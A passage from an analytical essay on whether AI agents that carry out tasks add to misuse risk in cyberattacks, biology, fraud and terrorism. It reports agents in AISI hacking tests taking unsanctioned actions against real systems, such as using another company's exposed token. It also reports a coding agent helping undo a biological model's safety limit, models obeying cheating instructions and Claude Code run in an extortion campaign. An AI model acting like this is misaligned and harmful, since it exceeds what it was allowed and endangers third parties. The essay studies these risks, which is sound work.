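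A South Korean gang is a more plausible example of less skilled attackers. Police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, which exposed about 8.2 million records, and said that the gang had mostly used ARTEX. But the suspects might have been novices who couldn't have carried out the attacks without ARTEX, or experienced criminals who used it to work faster. To tell which, investigators would have to establish what the suspects could do before they had it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says in a report that ARTEX lets "low-resourced criminals" mount complex attacks, but criminals who lack money or staff may still be skilled.

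The attackers did not need the best models either. The FBI says they mostly used inexpensive Chinese ones, which suggests that many real networks are much easier to enter than Zero Energy. The NCSC's annual report supports this. It found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, including deceptive messages and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. An agent that only does well-known things quickly can therefore do a lot of damage, and people who think carrying out tasks differs from giving information only in degree could reasonably cite this as evidence.

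The Jakarta Post mentions recent "AI-assisted" attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The term covers everything from asking a chatbot to improve an e-mail to leaving an agent running overnight, so it doesn't show which of these attacks needed an AI that carries out tasks.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Some agents have acted against real systems without a malicious user. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research computers during a test of hacking ability. Mobile Europe reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, took the other two.

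The activity varied in severity, and AISI described some of it as sustained and potentially harmful to real people and organisations. OpenAI gave details of the two cases involving its model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model used an access token that another company's agent had left exposed. In the other, it made a server inside its test environment reachable from the public internet, but the setup did not work. AISI later found in simulations that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

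These incidents are evidence of capability rather than misuse. Experts ran the tests, set the agents a hacking task and provided the computers, so the incidents don't show what an unskilled criminal could achieve. They do show that agents can select new targets on the way to a goal, which was one of the decisions that GTG-1002's operators kept for themselves. But an agent that selects its own targets might be a liability to an attacker, because it could attract attention by going after organisations that are of no use to them.

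### People with and without AI

To find out whether an agent makes an unskilled person dangerous, researchers would have to have novices attempt the same attack with and without one. Most comparisons in this field have instead had people and AI compete. In an April 2025 contest run by the training company Hack The Box, agents solved 19 of 20 easier challenges and roughly matched 403 human teams. People did far better than the agents on the final, multi-step challenges, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025).

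The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes a harder contest with nearly 18,000 human players. The best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges, which put it in the top tenth of all teams. The agents took human work to set up. One team spent about 500 hours building its system, and another spent 17 hours adjusting instructions for existing ones. Both contests predate the ranges and models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

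*CyberSecEval 3*, published by Meta in 2024, reports one of the few trials that compared people's performance with and without AI help. Meta had 62 employees, about half of them hacking experts, attempt hacking exercises first without AI and then with its Llama 3 405B model. It found no statistically significant improvement. Since everyone worked without AI first, practice and differences between the exercises could have affected the result. The trial also tested only advice, and from a model that is now old. No comparable trial appears to have given novices a modern agent, and AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker.

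Even without such a trial, we can work out where an AI that carries out the attack could differ in kind from one that only gives advice. On a computer, a perfect adviser could dictate every command, and a novice could type it in without understanding it. The adviser would supply nearly all the skill that an agent could, so by this standard the agent's skill makes only a difference of degree. Any difference in kind would have to come from the agent's labour or speed.

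Suppose an attack takes 2,000 commands (an invented figure), and a novice needs a minute to enter each one and report what happened. The attack would take the novice about 33 hours, or more than four eight-hour days. If nobody is watching the network, the attack still succeeds, but later than it would with an agent. If the defenders detect and remove intruders within a day, the novice has almost no chance, while an agent that needs three hours may succeed. How much difference an agent makes then depends on how agents and defenders perform against each other, which neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy tested. The FBI's experience with ARTEX suggests that the contest could be close. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the tool produces enough suspicious traffic to set off alarms, but often works too fast for defenders to coordinate a response.

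## Whether execution reaches the laboratory

An agent can carry out every step of an attack on a computer network itself, but in biology its work ends in a file unless a person or a machine turns that file into physical material. Bioengineers work in a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. The US National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) calls building the key point of the cycle, because that is where digital outputs become physical. Design is already much faster than it was. In drug discovery, software can take days to propose thousands of candidate molecules that would probably take researchers years.

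An example with invented numbers shows why the later stages matter. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of getting a design right and a 10% chance of then making it work at the bench. The project succeeds 5% of the time. An agent that designed perfectly would raise that to 10%, while a machine that did the bench work perfectly would raise it to 50%. Doubling the chance of success is still a serious increase in risk, but it is the most that better design could do here. How much execution changes the risk of biological misuse therefore depends on how much of the work between computer and bench AI can carry out, and on which skilled tasks it leaves to people.

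### Designing DNA

RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as agents. The agents had to design pieces of DNA, work with a simulated benchtop synthesiser (a machine that makes short pieces of DNA) and write a laboratory protocol. The targets were the gene for a harmless protein that glows green and a single gene segment from an influenza virus.

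All eight models produced coherent designs in at least some attempts, but only the newest did so reliably. According to *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a review of the RAND report, models released before GPT-5 consistently overlooked one detail needed for the pieces to join correctly in the laboratory. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right, and their designs passed every check, including one by experts. A few lines of code would have corrected the older models' mistake, but a novice unaware of it would have paid for useless DNA and discovered the problem only in the laboratory, if at all.

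There is less evidence on the influenza segment than on the harmless gene. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused every request that involved influenza, so Gemini 3 Pro was the only one of the three newest models that could have shown the same ability there. RAND's researchers warned against treating the refusals as effective protection, because the researchers had not seriously tried to get around them. Two older models, o3 and Claude Opus 4, also refused about half the requests for the harmless gene.

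RAND's report also includes one physical check, in which bacteria were given DNA that an agent running o3 had designed for the glowing protein. The colonies glowed green under ultraviolet light. Since o3 was among the models that usually missed the crucial detail, this was presumably one of its better attempts. The agent's protocol needed only minor changes, but the check does not show whether a novice could have recognised which ones to make. It also covered only one way of assembling DNA, and the researchers had chosen some of the components in advance.

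At this stage it makes little difference whether the AI system gives information or carries out a task. A DNA design is a string of letters, so a user would get the same thing from a chatbot that printed the right letters as from an agent that saved them in a file. The agents in the RAND test also worked with the synthesiser's interface, but a chatbot that gave perfect advice could tell someone what to enter. The newer models improved on the older ones in the quality of their answers.

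### Modifying a biological model in a weekend

Biologists also design with specialised AI models, which learn from genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text. Using or changing such a model normally takes skill in both biology and programming, and agents may be able to supply some of both. In another RAND report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents could manage their first interactions with these tools, and recommended testing separately whether agents can use them to design anything.

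In April 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a more ambitious case study by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes an experiment with Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2's developers had deliberately limited its ability to work with viruses that infect humans. Black, an expert, had earlier spent several weeks showing that someone could partly undo this limit. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, tried to repeat his result with Claude Code. She finished in one weekend, for about $760, and the agent never refused.

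How well she repeated it is less certain. On viral sequences held out for testing, the modified model's median perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a sequence, fell from 3.60 to 3.09. The improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

The comparison between one weekend and several weeks also overstates the agent's contribution. Lukosiute could use code that other researchers published after Black did his work. The test also had no control, such as a similar engineer working without AI or with a chatbot that could only advise, so the agent's share of the saving is unknown. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They still believe the agent almost certainly made the task meaningfully easier, which seems right given how little biology Lukosiute knew. They consider the current risk of misuse low because other public models already outperform the modified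 Evo 2 on the tasks that would matter.

By their account, Claude did "all the hard parts", but two skilled people were still involved. Lukosiute approved the agent's plan, helped it set up the rented computers and decided when to move on, and Black later verified the data it had collected. Lukosiute had rented too little storage, and the restart that followed erased the agent's memory of its earlier session. The agent then left out a correction it had already made to the data. She didn't notice the omission, and she lacked the training in biology that might have helped her see it.

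Even an agent that could write any program might not be able to build a powerful new biological model, because the data may not exist. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 with 2026 hardware. But the database of protein structures used to train it cost about $12 billion and took decades of work. Agents can make programming and training cheaper, but they can't measure a protein without equipment. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck, but they are unsure, because some dangerous but narrow abilities might require little data and agents could also gather scattered published results.

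### The warning from AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the companies that build the leading models, published an issue brief in the second half of 2026 on what agents and biological tools could do together. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* describes two kinds of risk. Agents could let less skilled people use existing tools by choosing the right tool, preparing its inputs and interpreting its outputs. They could also help experts design more dangerous threats than the experts could design alone. The first risk requires no advance in biology, because the tools already exist.

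The brief is right that safety testing an agent alone, or a biological tool alone, can miss what the two can do together. In the Evo 2 experiment, for example, the limit on the biological model was much less of an obstacle once a coding agent was available to work on it.

The brief is weak evidence that the danger is large, though. It draws on conversations with experts and on other people's research, and mostly describes what agents "may" or "could" do. It claims that agents may reduce the practical burden of carrying out a biological threat, but cites the 2024 study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, which tested chatbots, not agents, and found no measurable benefit. The brief also says that such help might not fundamentally change "the underlying scientific challenge".

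People who think physical execution is the main constraint can accept most of this and still doubt the conclusion. Someone has to make every design, keep it viable and test it, and this was slow work at Stepnogorsk even with the designers' protocols. A thousand more designs may even burden a group that can test only ten. On this view, better tools mainly help people who already have a good laboratory.

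The Frontier Model Forum thinks the constraint may loosen. It expects that agents may soon be able to coordinate whole workflows, including planning experiments and interpreting data, and it suggests that cloud laboratories could lower the barriers further. Whether the Forum is right depends on what an agent can obtain from these laboratories and what their robots can do.

### Ordering laboratory work

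Scientists can already order a good deal of laboratory work from their computers. R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world* describes the products of Benchling, which sells software for keeping laboratory records. Its customers can place one-click orders with several contract laboratories, which carry out work for other organisations. Benchling's newest product sends an experiment to a suitable instrument and returns the results to the scientist's electronic notebook. Another connects laboratory data to outside AI tools.

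Orders are placed on a computer, so an agent with access to a customer's account could presumably place one. Benchling's own AI system designs the method and drafts the notebook entry, then pauses while a human does the work at the bench, and continues when the data come back. Prime Medicine, which develops gene-editing therapies, used the system for what was mostly desk work, analysing its past experiments and designing follow-up studies, and said that this took days instead of months.

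Buying laboratory work also weakens the claim that an agent replaces helpers who might refuse or report a plan, because the buyer still depends on such people. Staff at a contract laboratory can ask what an order is for, and companies that sell DNA can screen what customers request. A group with its own robots would avoid these outsiders but would have to install, supply and repair the robots itself.

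Access to automated laboratories is therefore likely to be easiest for the people who need it least. A state programme can buy automated equipment, but it can also hire biologists. An employee of a drug company or a university may be able to use robots at work, and often has laboratory training too. A novice working alone has neither the training nor an institution to provide access. An agent that could direct a laboratory would help the novice only after someone had agreed to give one of them access to it.

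Even if a laboratory robot could supply bench skills that words can't teach, a novice wouldn't necessarily need an AI agent to use it. With perfect advice from an AI that only gives information, the novice could submit the same instructions to the same laboratory, perhaps a few hours later. In that case the agent would only save time, because the robot would supply the missing skills.

The agent would matter more if the laboratory work needed constant attention. Suppose a robot run requires a decision every few minutes for a week, based on readings that a novice would take too long to describe to a chatbot. An agent connected to the equipment could make those decisions, but a novice relying on a chatbot would fall behind. The case that agents differ in kind from chatbots is therefore strongest for long runs that need frequent decisions, and weakest for an order that anyone with the right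 instructions could place.

### Thirty-six thousand experiments

The largest demonstration so far comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with automated laboratories. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that their project used GPT-5 to help design and carry out more than 36,000 experiments in cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. People set the goal of making protein more cheaply, and the project beat the best previous result by 40%.

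That comparison doesn't show how much GPT-5 contributed. The earlier result came from different work, so the 40% reflects the scientists, the robots and the large number of experiments as well as the model. To isolate GPT-5's contribution, we would need to know what the same scientists could have achieved with the same robots and ordinary software for planning experiments.

If a technician could prepare 100 such experiments a day (an invented figure), the project's 36,000 would take 360 working days. Even a perfect adviser could not shorten that by much, because the time is spent doing the experiments. This supports the labour part of the automation argument, although robots accounted for most of the labour saved here.

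AutoDNA, an automated system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, suggests that people's work during some laboratory runs can become quite simple. It ran for about 200 hours while people restocked its supplies. Restocking still requires someone in the room, but it takes much less skill than doing the experiments. The system's builders supplied that skill beforehand, when they chose its operations and made them work.

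Better protocols can also reduce the need for skill, even without robots. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had improved the efficiency of a molecular cloning protocol 79-fold. Rodriguez and colleagues found that cloning was the task on which mid-2025 models often misled novices. An improved protocol is information, since a person or machine must still carry it out. It could help a novice succeed despite clumsy work, though a 79-fold gain in efficiency does not make success 79 times as likely.

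### Work that nobody has set up the robots for

The Ginkgo experiments were variations on one process. A laboratory that has automated a process can repeat it thousands of times with small changes, which an agent can choose. A harmful biological project would require several quite different processes, some involving living material that can die or become contaminated between steps. An agent's success in experiments like Ginkgo's is therefore weak evidence that it could carry out such a project.

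Ashu Singhal, Benchling's president, divides laboratory work into rough thirds. One third is repetitive, well defined and worth automating in-house. Another is best left to contract laboratories. The last consists of one-off experiments that may never justify the cost of automating them. For that reason, he told R&D World, he doesn't think humans will "ever fully leave the lab". He added that even where good equipment exists, getting the right inputs to it and making its data useful takes a lot of work.

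Singhal's company sells automation software, so he has little reason to understate what automation can do, although the company also sells software to the scientists who would remain. A survey by the Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit organisation in the life sciences, fits his account. Only 1% of professionals said AI provided value in the wet lab, and 13% saw value in automating workflows and experiments. The survey measures how useful AI is in ordinary organisations, which may be well behind the best demonstrations.

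A secret weapons project would probably include a lot of work from Singhal's last third, because its members would be doing something unusual, perhaps only once, and couldn't openly ask an equipment maker to adapt a robot for it. Ouagrham-Gormley's finding that experience with one organism helped little with the next also supports this, if it applies to robots as well as people. But Singhal's division is based on cost, and a well-funded group might pay to automate a process that no company would. Some parts of a harmful project would also be routine, and a robot could save the group much of the labour on those.

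The Active Site trial can't settle how much a robot would help a novice, because Hong and colleagues tested people who did the lab work by hand. A novice with a robot might do better at cell culture but still fail because the robot couldn't carry out the next step.

### Reading the results

An agent that directs equipment also has to interpret the results. A failed program usually returns an error message, but a failed experiment may produce a faint band in an image, an unexpected number or a dish in which nothing has grown, and each of these can have several causes. The advantage agents gain from correcting their own errors depends on interpreting such evidence correctly.

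OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, its test of this skill, on 6 November 2026 in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. The test has 100 routine tasks based on raw data from wet-lab work. According to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication DeepTech, OpenAI prepared the tasks with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. The tasks include photographs of gels (which separate molecules by size), plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings.

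The choice of raw data matters because earlier tests used charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, which tend to show experiments that worked. OpenAI points out that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. It reported that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fall short in some areas, and it said it was still working towards reliable laboratory assistance. The models are therefore still far from being agents that a novice could leave in charge of laboratory work.

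Interpreting one result is also easier than deciding what to do about it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test from the company Gamow Labs, tested whether agents could choose the next step from the records that a real laboratory had at the time. The 20 tasks came from drug discovery and genomics. Each had 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided, and biologists checked every task.

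| Agent's model | Average share of criteria met | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 34–48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 33–49% |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 23–37% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% | 23–34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 13–24% |

These scores probably understate how well the agents would make ordinary laboratory decisions. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model had passed too easily, so the final tasks are harder than average. Agents also earned marks for matching what one laboratory did, so they could lose marks for a different choice that would have worked as well. Each agent attempted each task only once.

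The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though a one-sentence hint showed that they had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist working with such an agent can supply that hint, but a novice usually can't, because knowing which fact matters at that moment is a large part of the skill the agent was supposed to replace.

GPT-6 Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Claude Opus 5.5 took 35, and their scores were almost the same. Speed may determine whether an attack on a network succeeds, but half an hour hardly matters in a laboratory if the wrong choice means growing the wrong cells for a week.

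## Whether agents add attackers and attempts

An agent no more skilled than its user could still make misuse more common by saving labour or replacing accomplices. The claim about labour is easiest to test in fraud, because software can do much of the work and fraudsters make enough attempts for researchers to count.

### Phishing at four cents an e-mail

A phishing e-mail tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Spear phishing aims at one particular person, which generally works better but takes research. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for information about a target, wrote a profile, composed and sent an e-mail, and recorded whether the target clicked on the link.

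Researchers recruited 101 people through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing e-mails, and randomly divided them into four groups. Of those who received ordinary spam, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for e-mails by human experts, 54% for e-mails by an AI tool working alone, and 56% when a person could check and change the tool's work before the e-mails went out.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the automated e-mails could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%, and the tie with the experts may be partly luck. The experts also wrote a single e-mail for their whole group, offering students a place on a research project, while the tool wrote a different one for each person. So the study didn't compare the tool with the best e-mail an expert could write to one target.

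The saving in labour is clearer. When the researchers did the tool's work by hand for four targets, each took them about 34 minutes, including 23 on research and 10 on writing. The tool did it for about four cents.

The study had no group that used a chatbot only to write the text, which would have been the right baseline for comparing execution with information. The timings allow a rough estimate. In an eight-hour day, a person could produce 14 such e-mails by hand, or 20 if a chatbot wrote the text instantly and the person did the research. Someone who only checked the tool's work could send between 110 and 180 (the paper gives two different figures for the checking time). Most of the time saved came from having the tool do the research, so a chatbot that could search the web would narrow the gap.

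### From cheaper attempts to more harm

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what phishing would earn. The expected revenue from one e-mail is

*p* × *q* × *m*

where *p* is the chance of a click, *q* the chance that a click leads to money, and *m* the amount. They set *m* at $136, an industry estimate. They had no good figure for *q*, so they borrowed one from ordinary marketing, where a median of 2.35% of clicks lead to a sale. An automated e-mail then brings in about $1.72. The estimates below subtract the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, as a measure of what the fraudster could have earned in an ordinary job.

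| E-mails | Human time per e-mail in the model | Estimated profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 15 minutes | −$4.00 |
| Human experts | 30 minutes | −$2.00 |
| Automated, with a person checking | 4 minutes 24 seconds | $36.50 |
| Fully automated | 1 minute | $94.80 |

The experts' e-mails and the automated ones are almost equally persuasive, so nearly all the difference in profit comes from the number sent, which automation increases by saving labour. Cheaper attempts might also bring in new fraudsters, because in this model spear phishing by hand pays less than an ordinary job and automated phishing pays far more. A newcomer would first have to get the tool from someone else or build it, which the researchers estimated would cost about $16,000.

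But the model leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, as Heiding and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that each paying victim takes two hours of the fraudster's time. The fully automated method then earns about 12 times as much per hour as the experts' method, instead of 30 times, because the fraudster spends most of the day on victims rather than e-mails.

Defences could remove much of the rest. In a separate test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing e-mails and none of 18 legitimate ones. A filter that stopped 97% of the automated e-mails would cut the expected revenue from each to about five cents, roughly the cost of sending it.

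Later research has not settled how much harm automated phishing does. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written e-mails with real phishing e-mails, but for ethical reasons it asked participants how suspicious the messages looked instead of trying to trick them. Evidence from criminals fits the labour argument better than the skill argument. According to Particle.news' *Major Study Finds Generative AI Has Yet to Transform Cybercrime*, researchers from Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde analysed 97,895 threads from underground forums and found AI used mostly in low-skill, high-volume schemes such as romance scams and social media bots. Criminals may keep their most profitable methods off such forums, though.

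Tools that let AI agents act have become common. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked 177,436 public tools that connect agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use that involved tools that change something, such as by sending an e-mail or making a payment, grew from 27% to 65%. Stein estimated use from downloads, 90% of which were for software development, so the figures show how easily a fraudster could find such a tool but not how many fraudsters have done so.

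### One operator and 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who saved labour by using Claude Code in an extortion campaign. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude searched for ways in, collected login details, moved through networks, sorted the stolen data and studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

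Anthropic concluded that one operator could now have the impact of a whole criminal team, although GTG-1002, the state-backed group that also used Claude Code, still had several people supervising the work. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Anthropic's Jacob Klein as saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". That seems too strong, because the operator had given Claude a file of preferred methods, and Anthropic describes part of Claude's role as guidance. When Klein compared one person with a team, he was also talking about what a "sophisticated actor" could do. The operator's case is therefore better evidence that an agent replaces a skilled criminal's colleagues than that it replaces the criminal's skill.

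The harm the agent added is harder to estimate. Nobody knows how many organisations this person would have attacked without it, and Anthropic's account lists demands but not payments. Payments would also understate the harm, because patients can suffer from the theft of their medical records whether or not a hospital pays.

Anthropic also describes North Korean operatives who might not have managed without AI. They had obtained remote programming jobs under false pretences to earn money for the regime, but appeared unable to do basic technical work or write professional messages without Claude. Earlier operatives had needed extensive training. This suggests AI can increase the number of offenders as well as attempts. But the operatives were still involved, passing the work off as their own, and a chatbot that wrote code and messages could have given them much of the same help.

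### Cheating through a machine

People who delegate a dishonest task may feel less responsible for it, and an agent may be less likely than a person to refuse it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested both effects in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In their first experiment, 597 people rolled a die ten times in private and earned the number they reported for each roll in cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it, with each machine group giving its instructions in a different way.

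| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. The researchers attribute the cheating to vague instructions, which let people profit from it without spelling it out. This doesn't explain why honesty fell to 75% among people who had to state every false number, which the researchers had not expected. The 15% figure may also make the dial look worse than it is, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as at least partial cheating.

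The effect was smaller when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as most users of agents do. The 390 participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions requested some cheating, and they did not request significantly more from machines than from people. Another 975 people acted as human agents and could earn money by following the instructions they received. Across the die-roll task and a second task about taxes, Köbis and colleagues found that human agents carried out roughly 25–40% of the instructions to cheat fully. Language models obeyed much more often, carrying out about 95% of these instructions on the die-roll task and 60% on the tax task.

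Köbis and colleagues infer that AI will increase dishonest behaviour even if people ask machines for no more cheating than they ask of each other. They expect people to delegate more often and machines to refuse less often than people do.

These experiments are weak evidence about grave crimes, since cheating on every roll was worth only about 25 cents on average. The die-roll task does predict some petty dishonesty outside the laboratory, such as fare-dodging and deceptive sales. Vague instructions could plausibly make people feel less guilty about fraud, since someone can tell an agent to bring in more money and avoid asking how. They would do much less to ease guilt about mass murder, because anyone who orders it knows what they have asked for.

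The difference in obedience might carry over to serious crimes, but it could be larger or smaller. The models cheated less readily on taxes than on dice, perhaps because tax evasion is a familiar wrong. Both models and people would probably refuse more often as requests became more serious. Criminals also choose accomplices they trust, whereas the human agents in the experiment were strangers.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found this in a game where group members must contribute to avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegation seems to depend on the task and on how people give instructions.

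### Accomplices who refuse or inform

Nobody in the die-roll experiment could report the person who had asked them to cheat, but the historical argument about accomplices relies on some of them informing as well as on some refusing to help. In 1605, for example, an anonymous letter, probably written by somebody who knew the plotters, warned an English lord to stay away from Parliament and so helped expose the Gunpowder Plot.

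It is unclear how often accomplices behave like this. Plots stopped by an informer are easier to find than those that ended quietly when a friend said no, and neither kind shows how many groups kept their secret. Aum Shinrikyo had many members with technical training and still carried out its sarin attack. Breivik avoided the problem by choosing a plan he could carry out alone. Accomplices are therefore a safeguard mainly against people who can't carry out their plan alone and have no loyal group to help them.

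An agent could remove that safeguard only for work it can do. It could replace a programmer, a translator or a researcher, but not someone who drives a van, handles a pathogen or collects cash. A plan that needs even one such person still includes someone who might reveal it. Köbis and colleagues add that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a human, so an attacker who uses an agent to avoid informers might leave a detailed record instead.

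### Boko Haram's AI units

The most complete evidence on how an armed group uses AI is about Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency centred on north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members for *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published in July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members described asking ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots for help with weapons, tactics and reviews of past attacks.

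AI gave the factions information and guidance, but it did not carry out tasks for them or replace human helpers. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that factions set up teams of 5 to 20 people to question the models, and that Islamic State operatives provided training, laptops and paid subscriptions. Lower-ranking fighters generally had no access and had to send their questions to commanders or to these teams. AI therefore strengthened an existing organisation but gave its members little new ability to act alone.

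Even so, the advice may have saved labour. One former fighter told Juelich that his group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. If he was right, the same 200 men could in principle have carried out ten attacks instead of one. Information can therefore also increase the number of attempts, which weakens the automation argument's contrast between advice and execution.

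The evidence for that gain is a former fighter's memory, however. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International quotes her as writing that several improvements together enabled drone attacks "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". The quotation compares several improvements with one, so it does not show what the group could have done without AI.

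The study also provides little evidence of what armed groups would do with today's agents. ASIS International dates most of the AI use to 2024, when AI tools that could take actions were much less widespread. Accounts of when the interviews took place differ. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026.

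Other groups reportedly use AI in similar ways. DW reports that researchers believe JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali, used AI to help modify drones. It also reports that extremists share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The evidence so far supports that view for chatbots, but there is almost no evidence about agents.

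### Why fraud and mass killing may respond differently

Cheap attempts should matter most to fraudsters, because many people want money and a failed e-mail costs its sender almost nothing. But losses would probably grow more slowly than the number of attempts. In Heiding and colleagues' model, with the median value of *q*, an automated e-mail gets money from about 1.3% of recipients. If each e-mail has the same independent chance, sending 10 to everyone in a town would defraud 12% of residents at least once, and sending 100 would defraud 72%. Ten times as many e-mails would therefore produce only six times as many victims, and another tenfold increase would multiply the number of victims by less than 1.5. In reality, growth would slow sooner as people became suspicious and companies improved their filters.

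Someone who plans a mass killing usually can't keep trying. If half of all attempts end with the attacker dead or in prison, an attacker makes two attempts on average, however cheap the software is. An agent would matter more during preparation, by letting one person finish work that would otherwise need a team. That could add attackers, and even a very small number would change the risk. In the earlier example, the expected number of people in a country both willing and able to commit mass murder with a pathogen was 0.1. One more such person would raise that number to 1.1, eleven times as high.

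Attacks on computers can combine the two patterns. An extortionist whose agent fails to get into one network can try another, much as a fraudster can move on to another target, but that network may belong to an ambulance service, where an attack could endanger lives.

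## Whether execution is easier to refuse, detect and block

An agent depends on accounts, computing time and other companies' services throughout a task, and those companies can cut it off, whereas nobody can take back a chatbot's answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that each action had an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm. A task of 10 actions would then raise at least one alarm 40% of the time, and a task of 100 actions would do so more than 99% of the time. A long attack chain would therefore be easier to catch as well as harder to complete.

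But each action may look innocent on its own, in which case a hundred may raise no more suspicion than one. An attacker can also download an open model and run it privately, so that no provider can see the requests or shut the model off.

### Refusing a task and failing at it

A model's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that it declines. An agent that doesn't refuse may still fail, so the harm it can do depends on both:

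share of harmful tasks completed = (1 − refusal rate) × success rate on the tasks it attempts

An agent that never refuses harmful tasks but succeeds at only 5% of them completes the same share as one that refuses 90% and succeeds at half the rest. A low refusal rate is therefore a small risk while the agent's competence is also low, but the risk grows if the agent improves and still doesn't refuse.

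In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured refusal and competence separately. They turned AgentHarm's 110 basic tasks into 440 by varying how much detail and help each one gave. Agents could earn partial credit, so the scores below are averages, not shares of tasks completed.

| Model tested in 2024 | Tasks refused | Score on tasks not refused | Overall harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1% | 83% | 82% |
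| GPT-4o | 49% | 90% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 91% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 91% | 33% | 4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at least as competent as Mistral Large 2, so its much lower harm score came from refusing. Llama 3.1 405B refused most tasks and did the others badly, although the Llama models often had trouble writing commands in the required format.

Li and colleagues ran 50 AgentHarm tasks on newer models in 2026, and most of the models scored low. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.04, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 0.06, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.20, and Grok 4.20 scored 0.74. These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2024 because the sample and the grading differed. The models are capable, so the low scores probably reflect refusals more than incompetence.

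AgentHarm's tools are simulated, but Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, tested whether agents carried out harmful tasks on a working computer isolated from the outside world. Half of the 104 tasks in their benchmark, CUAHarm, are ordinary malicious prompts, such as a request for fake news. The other half require the agent to do something to the computer, such as switching off its firewall, and a program then checks whether the firewall is off.

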